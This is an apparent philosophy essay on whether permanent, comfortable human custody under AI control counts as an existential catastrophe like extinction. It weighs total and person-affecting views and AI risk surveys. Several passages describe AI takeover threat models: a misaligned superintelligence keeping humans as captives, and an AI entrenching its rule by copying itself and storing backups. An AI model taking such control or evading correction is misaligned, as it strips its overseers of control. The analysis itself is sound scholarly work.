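One argument for Dichotomy is that civilisations converge. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent, much as a passing object either escapes a planet's gravity or falls in. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who could be an uploaded human or an AI. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep the same goals.

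A more economic version of the argument is that people's selfish wants are usually easy to satisfy, so once people are rich enough, even a weak desire to do good might determine how they spend almost all the rest of their wealth. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this. Some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People with moral aims can also be wrong about morality, and might, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

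One reader of *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, defended a limited form of convergence. People who want to do whatever turns out to be right might come to agree as they share information. But if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no amount of information will make them agree. An AI with fixed goals would presumably be more like the people who want to help particular animals.

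Another argument is that value has a ceiling, and that most surviving civilisations would get close to it. In one version, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = f(Σvᵢ(o))

where vᵢ(o) is the well-being of person i in that outcome, or zero if the person never exists. The function f always rises but never passes an upper limit. Because f always rises, this theory ranks any two certain outcomes exactly as the total view does. It gives different advice about risks, because extra happy lives add almost nothing near the ceiling.

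MacAskill and Assadi see the appeal of the idea that value has a ceiling. They imagine a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people living in peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Their common-sense intuition is that people shouldn't give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction, however good the better future would be. But the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it and high enough that humanity hasn't nearly reached it already.

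There also seems to be no matching limit on how bad the future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a happy civilisation in one of them is already near the upper limit on value, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Such a limit therefore does little to defend maxipok, because anyone who gives that worst future more than a minuscule probability would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation.

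A low ceiling would also be an awkward defence of the standard view of AI control. If only total well-being matters, and a hundred billion happy people are enough to get near the ceiling, an AI that kept that many happy people in custody would get near it too. Futures might then fall into two sharp groups, but survival in custody would be in the good one.

The strongest argument for grouping custodial survival with extinction is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is thousands of times better than the alternatives, a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. An AI with slightly wrong goals might produce none of it, even if it treated people kindly.

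The evidence is mixed on whether the best possible experiences would be far better than the best people have known. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey that *Beyond Existential Risk* cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But how bright or loud something seems rises only with the logarithm of its physical intensity, and pleasure may follow a similar pattern. The paper also presents a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of the reader's life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years apparently doesn't think the best possible experience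 is 1,200 times better than the best they have known. However, people didn't evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of far more. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic on the question.

If they are wrong to hesitate, many futures under human control could also lose most of their possible value. People might never look for valorium, or might settle on the wrong thing. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* took roughly this view, and doubted that humanity would get far above zero percent of the possible value without reflecting thoroughly on how to use its resources. On that view, AI takeover is one of many ways to lose nearly all of that value, and an ordinary, prosperous human future may be another.

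MacAskill and Assadi's strongest reply is that different groups may divide the universe among themselves, and some may use their share much better than others. This reply applies even if the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good. The distances between stars could make a star system easy to defend, so the original division might last indefinitely. The future could then achieve any share of the possible value, depending on who got what. An AI that took over could also leave part of the universe to people. One reader objected that with a vast number of groups, the differences between them would average out, so most surviving futures would have similar value and avoiding extinction beforehand would matter most. This seems right for a vast number of independent groups, but much less so for a handful of states or AI systems.

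MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over both possibilities, which puts some probability on futures of intermediate value. They admit that this argument is too quick, because the possibility that Dichotomy is true could dominate the calculation if the best futures would be far better in that case. They reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories with still higher stakes, with no obvious stopping point.

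### Does anything else last?

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that one possible defence of Maxipok supports a different rule. The defence is that every effect short of existential catastrophe eventually fades. Wars and dictatorships, for example, usually end. But if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed or displaced everyone could carry on such a civilisation, so this rule would give people no reason to work on AI alignment.

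MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise because they think lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups in many places and checking later versions against the original. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AI to make the regime permanent.

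One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that even an AI regime would stay the same, because an AI would keep learning about the world and new evidence might change the meaning of the concepts that define its goals. This would make a permanent world government less likely, but custodial survival would also be less likely to last. It is hard to argue both that an AI's control would last forever and that all milder kinds of lock-in would fade.

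### What an AI might leave

*Beyond Existential Risk* includes an example of an existential catastrophe that humans survive. A misaligned superintelligence takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but it conserves human beings as people have conserved giant pandas. The paper assumes the future's low value as part of the example, rather than inferring it from the humans' captivity.

A partly aligned AI might care about happiness but not about freedom, or it might keep most of the universe and let people use the rest as they liked. In either case, it could plausibly leave 10 or 50 percent of the value that people would otherwise have achieved. People outside philosophy also take this possibility seriously, since some respondents to surveys about AI risk deny that disempowerment is always a catastrophe.

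Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AI taking lasting control. They divide this into an 8 percent chance that the AI leaves almost none of the future's value, a 6 percent chance that it leaves 10 percent of it, and a 6 percent chance that it leaves 50 percent. They also assume that the future keeps its full value if AI doesn't take over. The expected loss is then about 8 + 5.4 + 3, or 16.4 percent of the full value.

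Suppose a research project could not make a takeover less likely but could improve a partly aligned AI, so that it left 50 percent of the full value whenever it would otherwise have left 10 percent. The project would have a 6 percent chance of saving 40 percent of the full value, an expected gain of 2.4 percent. That is as good as removing 2.4 percentage points of extinction risk. The table shows how someone who counts only the probability of existential catastrophe would value the project.

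| Loss that counts as drastic | Probability of existential catastrophe from AI | Reduction in that probability from the project |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95 percent | 8 percent | None |
| More than 80 percent | 14 percent | 6 percentage points |
| 50 percent or more | 20 percent | None |

The beliefs about AI, the expected loss and the project's benefit are the same in every row. Under the strictest threshold, the project only turns one OK outcome into a better one, while under the loosest it only makes a catastrophe less bad. MacAskill and Assadi's formula would also leave out the benefit under the loosest threshold, because it gives every catastrophe a value of zero. One could fix this by adding the term (1 − Pₓ)(Lₓ − L_b), where L is the expected value of the future if a catastrophe happens, and measuring the existential impact against L_b instead of zero.

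People who use the concept have not agreed on a threshold. MacAskill and Assadi describe a drastic loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would, which seems to exclude a loss of 50 percent. Greaves surveys several definitions and says her arguments for preferring one to another are often far from conclusive. The prediction market question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* sets the bar for "okay" at 20 percent of the maximum attainable value and also requires that existing people don't die or suffer some other awful fate. An outcome that kept 50 percent of that value but killed everyone alive today would therefore not count as okay.

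### Separating survival from quality

MacAskill had earlier proposed dividing the subject differently, in an online exchange with Ord. They were discussing a simple model in which the value of humanity's future is

V = v̄ × τ

where τ is how long the future lasts and v̄ is its average value over time. MacAskill wanted to treat survival, which raises τ, separately from trajectory changes, which raise v̄. He thought that τ was plausibly close to all-or-nothing, because humanity will probably either die out fairly soon or last for billions of years. But v̄ could be anywhere between the best and worst possible levels. Concentrating on drastic changes therefore makes sense for τ and much less sense for v̄.

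In this model, extinction shortens τ, whereas custodial survival may cause loss only by lowering v̄. It may leave τ unchanged, or even lengthen it if the AI is good at preventing disasters. Survival deserves more weight if surviving civilisations nearly always become good ones, but quality deserves more if the future might be bad overall, since lengthening a bad future makes things worse while improving its quality always helps.

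Ord thought the model was useful but preferred to keep existential risk in it. He pictured a curve of the chance that humanity still has its potential at each future date, which rises when existential risk is reduced. In many existential catastrophes that people survive, history continues but adds little value, so it is reasonable to treat it as having stopped. Ord acknowledged that this approximation fails if the catastrophe leads to a vastly negative future. It also fails if an AI leaves 50 percent of the value.

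MacAskill has since developed the idea in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series that covers preventing autocracy after the arrival of advanced AI, rights for AI systems and the governance of space. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi suggest that altruists concerned with the long term should work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. The world government they describe would easily qualify, and so would the project to improve a partly aligned AI. The 0.1 percent figure is also a threshold, but it is meant to identify decisions worth attention, and people would still have to compare the size of the effects.

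### The case for keeping one category

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* offered probably the best defence of the original concept, arguing that maxipok is a heuristic, so people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules they might realistically use. MacAskill and Assadi test a stronger claim than Bostrom made, that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action near the best overall must also be almost as near the best at reducing existential risk. A few counterexamples can refute that claim, but to replace a rule of thumb, people need practical advice on how to find better options.

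The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which perhaps most permanent, predictable moves away from the best futures would leave civilisation with less than 10 percent of the value it could otherwise have had. Most such moves would then be existential catastrophes, though there could be exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a worthless one. For AI, this would mean that partly aligned systems are usually either nearly good enough or nearly worthless. This is a prediction about AI systems that may be true, but the total view provides no evidence for it.

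Another defence doesn't rely on Dichotomy. Bostrom argues that our present understanding of value may be confused, so we should preserve and, if possible, improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Extinction and permanent AI control would both end that ability. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient, and argues for putting the world in a position to begin a good process of reflection. The loss of this ability is a good reason to study extinction and AI control together, but it doesn't make them equally bad, because a future in which we permanently lose control could keep half its value or none.

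A broad goal may also be easier to agree on. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. The argument works best for extinction, because if governments disagreed about whether a comfortable life under AI control was a catastrophe, they would first have to settle part of the dispute about values that the agreement was meant to avoid.

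## Can the definition be defended without impersonal value?

A person can reject the total view and still think that humanity's future matters a great deal. Several philosophers have argued that it matters because of what people owe their ancestors, what they have built together, or what gives their own lives meaning. None of these arguments starts by adding up the good lives that might exist. If any of them counts equally against extinction and comfortable custodial survival, then Bostrom and Ord can classify both as existential catastrophes without relying on the total view.

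Some of these arguments don't fit a strict person-affecting view either. The end of a shared project, for example, might be bad without being bad for anyone in particular.

### Humanity's future as a shared project

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes at length from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks that ethics in this area should rest on a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of science and philosophy, artistic and cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Adams thinks the shape of human history matters beyond the total or average welfare of the people alive at any one time, just as the shape of a person's life matters to them beyond how good each moment is.

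Extinction ends this project, so on Adams's view there is a strong reason to avoid it, even if it is painless. Custody ends only part of the project, because people in custody can still raise children and write books. But they can't work towards a more just society, because the AI decides how society runs, and their research is little more than a hobby if the AI has already answered the main scientific questions. On this view, then, much of the harm comes from losing control, and keeping eight billion people in custody instead of 10 million would do little to remedy it.

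Adams also cares about continuity, which helps explain why Torres's case of the uploaded extremist, whose copies kill everyone and then live happily in space, is a catastrophe. The copies originated on Earth, but they end nearly every human tradition. Adams's view fits other parts of Bostrom's classification less well. A society that governed itself justly for a billion years without reaching technological maturity would have carried on most of the project, yet Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation. It is also unclear whether custody is nearly as bad as extinction on Adams's view, since families, friendships and the arts survive.

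### Debts to past generations

The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. The EA Forum's *ethics of existential risk*, a wiki entry that summarises Ord's arguments, quotes Burke to explain why a generation that allowed an existential catastrophe might be failing all the generations before it. Bostrom similarly suggests that we may have a duty to preserve what our ancestors passed on to us and hand it on safely.

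*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* applies this idea to a difficult case in which everyone alive agrees to bring about humanity's extinction, and nobody will exist later to complain. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that this would still wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

Whether custody would wrong them too depends on what they sacrificed for. A woman who went hungry so that her children could eat might be glad to learn that her descendants were safe and well fed. A man who died fighting for his country's independence probably wouldn't be, because the AI would have taken that independence away. The argument also applies only to things people do or could have prevented. If everyone were killed by an asteroid that nobody could have stopped, the last generation would not have betrayed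 anyone, but a generation that carelessly built the AI that took over might have.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replied that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and that the argument from the past assumes without support that people can benefit from coming into existence, which person-affecting theorists usually deny. Her second objection is weaker in the case of custody, because the people in custody exist. We can say that they lack a freedom their ancestors fought to give them without claiming that existence benefits anyone. The argument from the past may therefore be stronger against custody than against an extinction that everyone chose.

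### Ord's other moral grounds

In *Existential risk*, the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also appeals to what he calls civilisational virtues. He suggests that we can judge humanity's character as a whole, much as we judge a person's. In an interview quoted in the EA Forum entry, he says that neglecting existential risks shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". This criticism applies whether the neglect leads to extinction or to custody. But it would apply equally if people took the same reckless risk and avoided both outcomes, so we can't use it to judge how bad either outcome is. If people handed control to an AI after long and careful thought, the criticism might not apply.

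Ord's argument from cosmic significance is more relevant to control. Humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand reasons and act on them. If so, Ord writes, responsibility for the history of the universe is "entirely on us", and extinction would remove the only beings who could deliberately make the universe better. People in custody could still study the universe and tell right from wrong, but they could do almost nothing about what they learned. On this argument, the loss of control is a large part of what is wrong with their situation, unless the AI itself responds to moral reasons. In that case a moral agent would still be in charge, and Ord's definition of "humanity" includes new kinds of moral agents that people create.

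He also appeals to concern for people alive today. This is the person-affecting case again, so it counts against custody only if existing people are worse off under it.

### Appendix B and the argument from collapse

In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, *Population ethics and existential risk*, Ord (2020) compares the total view with theories based on average well-being and with person-affecting views. He argues that person-affecting views often have counterintuitive results, particularly about whether it matters to avoid creating lives that are bad for the people who live them. He concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even when we consider theories on which it might not matter.

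In the main text, Ord also argues that disagreement over whether concern for future generations gives us a reason to avoid extinction makes little practical difference. He grants that on some theories it gives us none. But he thinks that "all but the most implausible" of these theories give great importance to protecting future generations from other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation, and most things that threaten extinction also threaten collapse.

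Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, agrees with Ord's conclusion but makes three objections to this argument. All three also matter if we replace collapse with custody.

Aird's first objection is about the size of the loss. On the theories Ord has in mind, a collapse is bad because the people living through it have worse lives than people would otherwise have had. People who are never born because of it don't count. In the earlier example, 10¹⁴ people live in custody over a billion years. If each life were 10 percent worse than a free life, the loss would be equivalent to 10¹³ lives. That is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today, but only a thousandth of the loss on the total view, which is about 10¹⁶ lives. Even the smaller loss counts only on theories that let us compare the people in custody with the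 different people who would have been born in a free world.

The second objection concerns asymmetric theories, on which adding a good life doesn't make the world better but adding a bad life makes it worse. Aird guesses that most lives after a collapse would be roughly neutral or somewhat good. If so, these theories may give no reason to prevent many possible collapses. The objection is even stronger for custody, because we have assumed that people there live comfortably.

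Aird also doubts that a collapse would last, because humanity might well recover or die out within thousands of years. This objection is weaker when a powerful AI holds humanity in custody, since the AI could prevent both recovery and extinction. Ord's practical argument therefore works fairly well for an AI that treats people badly for millions of years, but not for one that treats them well.

### Why present lives may depend on future ones

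Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), defends the importance of humanity's future by considering what it means to people who are already alive. He asks us to imagine that we will each live a full life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler thinks many things we now value would seem less worth doing in these worlds. People might see little point in searching for a cancer cure that was decades away, and might even find less meaning in writing or scholarship. He concludes that we depend on people living after us far more than we usually notice.

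A person-affecting theorist can accept this argument, since the people who lose something are alive. The argument gives a reason to prevent even a painless extinction, but only if people know it is coming, because without warning nobody would have time to lose their sense of purpose.

Later generations still exist in custody, so parents can pass on recipes, songs and religious beliefs. But activities that depend on later generations making real decisions, such as reforming a constitution, lose their point. Some people would care about this enormously and others hardly at all. The argument also gives little support to very large estimates of what is at stake. Work may seem pointless if humanity is about to end, but I doubt that many people need humanity to last a billion years rather than a million to enjoy their work.

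### Keeping the ability to find out what is valuable

Bostrom's option-value argument is that we should keep the ability to find out which futures would be best. He thinks we should try to reach a position where our successors have much better judgement, can cooperate globally, and have far greater technology and resources, without their values having been corrupted along the way.

This doesn't mean that humanity should stay as it is. Bostrom compares our situation to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and stable again in space, but if it only hovers in between, it will eventually run out of fuel and crash. He thinks humanity has to keep moving towards a safer position, although nobody knows the best way to do it.

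Extinction and permanent custody both stop people from correcting their mistakes about what is valuable, so this argument supports grouping them together better than the other arguments do. It also explains why custody could be a disaster even if it seemed pleasant to everyone at the time. But on this argument, human control matters only because it lets people correct mistakes. If the AI were better than people at finding out what is valuable, and acted on what it found, human control might add nothing.

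The argument also relies on impersonal value more than it first appears. An option is worth keeping only if it might lead to something worth having. Someone certain that creating good lives adds no value would want to keep the option only for the sake of people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone unsure would have a stronger reason, but much of it would come from the possibility that an impersonal view is correct.

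Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine a method that weights each theory's estimate of value by how likely a person thinks the theory is to be true. As the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the options that are best on the total view, even for people who think that view is probably false. It also favours those that are best on critical-level views, which count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some set level. Someone who gave the total view a 1 percent chance of being right would treat 10¹⁶ possible lives as though they were 10¹⁴, which is still more than ten thousand times the present population.

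Cremer and Kemp point out that it is an open question whether we can compare values across moral theories in this way. They also doubt that we can keep every option open. We presumably want to keep only the valuable ones, so we need some idea of which those are. Bostrom himself notes that monitoring everyone on Earth to suppress dangerous technologies could lead to permanent repression.

### Bad, or overwhelmingly bad?

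Bostrom mentions several other reasons to prevent existential catastrophes, each in a sentence or two and in general terms. They look quite different when we apply them to the two cases separately.

| Reason | Extinction | Comfortable custody |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong preferences about the future | It frustrates almost all of them | It frustrates the wish for self-government but may satisfy many others |
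| Policy should follow informed democratic deliberation | Most people would probably choose to prevent it | How people would choose is much less clear, though custody would also end their power to choose again |
| God might not want people to destroy his creation | People would have destroyed the human part of it | Humanity survives, so the answer depends on what God wants people to do |
| If a small genocide is wrong, killing everyone is wrong too | The comparison applies directly to deliberate killing | The AI kills nobody |

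Even a theory on which both outcomes are bad may not make preventing them a priority. The EA Forum entry points out that existential risk may be harder to reduce than many other problems, such as the suffering of farmed animals. On the total view, it adds, the enormous stakes make up for this. Someone who thinks existential risk is only about as important as other major problems may reasonably decide to work on something else.

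A summary in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017) overlooks this distinction. It presents the welfare of future generations as our "number one moral concern" whether we start from consequences, rules, virtue or keeping options open. The arguments above support a weaker claim. Bostrom allows that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary greatly between moral theories. Cremer and Kemp think that appeals to virtue and to duties between generations explain why people should care about extinction, but not why the distant future should come first.

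### Whose vision of the future?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp also object that the concept rests on values few people share. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Ord writes that if we reach safety, "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. A transhumanist may think slower technological progress threatens humanity's potential, while other people think faster progress does.

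To show how unusual this vision is, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. The second survey covers only the members of one organisation, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but worry that relying on one such view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

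One reply is that every field attracts people who care unusually strongly about its subject, and that this does little harm if people with other values are well represented elsewhere. Another is that people who don't exist yet can't answer surveys, so relying on present opinion isn't neutral between generations. These replies are a reasonable defence of research but a much weaker defence of policies that everyone would have to live under, such as the global surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a way to stop small groups from destroying civilisation.

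In the Intergenerational Justice Review, Johannes Kattan defends the vagueness of "potential" because he thinks a more definite concept would amount to dictating a moral goal to society. He still accepts Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study extinction separately. The journal's editors object in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) that European intellectuals 800 years ago would have described humanity's potential very differently. They propose defining existential risks as risks of a breakdown so severe that the survivors can barely meet their basic needs.

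This definition is easier to apply, and it clearly excludes comfortable custody. But it also excludes every takeover in which the AI keeps people well fed, no matter how much control they lose. Many people who have no interest in settling space would still want to count permanent loss of self-government as an existential catastrophe.

Some people who accept total utilitarian ideas also make this criticism. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that an "existential catastrophe" need not threaten anyone's existence, and that people living through one might not notice anything wrong. For example, a civilisation might live happily on Earth until the Sun died, without ever settling other star systems. Arepo argues that the definition would also make it an existential catastrophe if everyone adopted a theory of population other than the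 total view or something like it. Arepo strongly favours the total view and similar theories, but thinks the terms bias the discussion towards them.

The best reply is that what counts as a loss depends on which theory of value is correct, not on which theory people adopt. If the total view is true, a civilisation that never settles other star systems loses almost everything. If it is false, that civilisation may have lost nothing, and "existential catastrophe" would be the wrong name. This answers the logical objection, but Arepo is probably right that readers told that an AI might cause an "existential catastrophe" are likely to imagine mass death. Like MacAskill, Arepo would prefer to discuss survival and the quality of the future separately.

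In a comment on the essay, another reader complained that the terms "humanity" and "future people" lead people to forget about animals. A defender quoted Ord's explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral arguments, and that he also cares about what humans do to others. The critic replied that many people will never see this explanation.

### Would extinction wrong anyone?

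Some philosophers question how bad extinction itself is. Bostrom mentions James Lenman, who argued in 2002 that it is largely a matter of indifference when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Humanity will end eventually, so some generation must be the last. Scheffler's argument doesn't fully answer this, because delaying extinction may only change which generation lives without successors. Defenders of the total view can simply reply that a later end allows more people to live good lives. Adams could reply that it lets people get further with the shared project.

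Finneron-Burns argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, and not because it prevents billions of people from being born. On her contractualist approach, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so a painless extinction that everyone freely accepted might wrong nobody. But the people living in custody do exist, and they could object to a principle that let an earlier generation give away their control over their own lives. A contractualist might therefore object more strongly to custody than to voluntary extinction, which is the reverse of the total view's ranking in the earlier example.

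In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) answer Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who both deny that extinction is wrong because it prevents good lives. Beard and Kaczmarek challenge their shared assumption that never coming into existence can't harm the people who might have existed. One way to soften this assumption, which Parfit defended late in his life, is to say that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. We can then say that a happy person has received something good without claiming that anyone would be worse off if that person had never been born.

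Torres has argued that being extinct can't be bad because nobody would be around to experience it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that the same reasoning would show that death isn't bad for the person who dies. He argues that death is bad compared with the life the person would otherwise have had, and that extinction may be bad compared with a flourishing future. The comparison with death shows that something can be bad even if nobody experiences it, but it won't persuade a strict person-affecting theorist, because a person who dies once existed and had something to lose. Torres's argument also doesn't show that custody is harmless, since plenty of people would be around to experience it.

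### The costs of person-affecting views

Impersonal views may have troubling consequences, but so do the alternatives. On some person-affecting views, for example, it would be wrong for me to put up with the pain of scratching my finger to make a wonderful future possible if, apart from the scratch, everyone now alive would have an equally wonderful life either way. This is because I would be slightly worse off and, on these views, the people in that future don't count.

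This example comes from Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. The paper's main argument is about a woman called Anna. Surgeons can divide her brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body, creating two people, Lefty and Righty, with her memories and personality. Without the operation, Anna's life is worth 80 units. With it, she has 70 units beforehand, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each afterwards. If Lefty and Righty are extra people whose happiness doesn't count, many person-affecting views imply that Anna shouldn't have the operation, even though it seems better for her. If their happiness does count, these views face the same problems as the total view. They could require happy people to split into enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. If humans reproduced by splitting, everyone alive might also have to give up almost all their happiness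 for an eight-in-ten-million chance of a long future. Some people may find this easier to accept when the benefits go to their own later selves, and Thornley admits having no further argument against them.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, compares two outcomes. In the first, one present person has a great life and two future people have okay lives. In the second, the present person has an okay life and two different future people have great lives. A person-affecting theorist may say that the second can't be better, because it isn't better for anyone. But if it doesn't matter who has which life, the second is exactly as good as a third outcome, in which the original three people exist and the present person and one of the future people have great lives. The third outcome is better than the first, since one person gains and nobody loses, so the second must be better than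 the first too. To avoid this conclusion, we have to deny that people's identities make no difference, that making someone better off without making anyone worse off is an improvement, or that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

Wilkinson reaches similar results from other assumptions, and extends them to larger future populations by assuming that adding an extremely happy person doesn't make an otherwise good change bad. Both outcomes in these comparisons always contain some future people, so the results apply more directly to custody than to extinction. If lives in custody were merely okay, and a free future would contain more people with great lives, the free future could be better even if people alive today would prefer the takeover. If lives in custody were just as good as free lives, these results would not show that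 the free future was better, because its main advantage would be its larger population.

Chappell proposes a compromise between the two kinds of view. He thinks we have strong reasons to care about people who exist already or will exist anyway, and weaker reasons to bring more good lives into existence. This explains why deciding to have a child doesn't make up for letting another child drown. It also gives us a reason not to sterilise everyone and use up the Earth's resources, even if doing so would make everyone alive happier.

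The weaker reasons could be very weak and still support Bostrom's grouping. In the earlier example, extinction took 320 billion years of life from existing people, equivalent to 3.2 billion lives of 100 years, and prevented 10¹⁶ future lives. Comfortable custody prevented 99 percent of those future lives and took nothing from existing people. If values add up, custody is at least half as bad as extinction when each possible life counts for more than about one three-millionth as much as an existing one. It is at least 90 percent as bad when each possible life counts for more than about one three-hundred-thousandth as much.

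## What do published AI risk estimates count as catastrophe?

Some researchers ask how likely AI is to destroy most of the future's value. Others ask about extinction or disempowerment, or about how many people AI might kill. A published probability of AI catastrophe may therefore cover futures in which people live comfortably under AI control as well as mass death. Someone who gives little or no weight to possible future lives can't tell from such a number how worried to be.

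### The 2026 Summit survey

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The organisers published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to share them. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half were between 14 and 50 percent.

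The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents could include pandemics or nuclear war. At least one respondent, who thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, attributed most of their probability to the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The 25 percent is therefore not strictly an estimate of AI risk, though many of the comments were about AI.

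Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that the future might not be bad even then. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences kept a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today no longer existed. A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excludes a deliberate handover to AI successors that share many of those values. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

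Respondents who agree about what is likely to happen can give very different answers depending on which of these readings they use. Suppose two respondents both see an 8 percent chance of extinction, a 7 percent chance that AI takes control and preserves almost nothing people value, and a 10 percent chance that AI takes control but acts on human values. One answers 25 percent because she counts every permanent loss of control, while the other answers 15 percent because he counts only futures in which human values are lost.

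Commenters objected to the sample. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which the commenter thought represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. People who expect little danger from AI, or who think powerful AI is far away, are also less likely to become leaders in AI safety. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with similar views, but thought the answers still showed a wide range of opinion.

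Respondents to the survey also rated how people working on existential risk should direct additional resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more". Work on "better futures", which aims to improve the long-term future beyond ensuring that humanity survives, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources that came mostly from respondents who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

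Fifty-eight of the respondents each chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

The question was about additional resources, so a low score here doesn't mean that respondents thought the risk was low. One respondent said they had favoured whatever seemed most neglected. A critic also pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have voted for every area to grow.

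If a dictator used AI to rule the world for ever, most people would lose their power but at least one human would keep it. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether this is "human disempowerment", so the 25 percent may partly leave out the danger that, according to the allocation results, they most wanted to do more about.

### Estimates of lost value

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at 1 in 10. His estimate covers both extinction and a future in which humanity survives under AI control but loses most of its potential, and it doesn't give a separate probability for each.

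*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) used Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe. It attributed a catastrophe to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 responded. Their median probability for an existential catastrophe from AI was 10 percent with no time limit and 5 percent for the next 50 years. The means were 23 percent and 12 percent.

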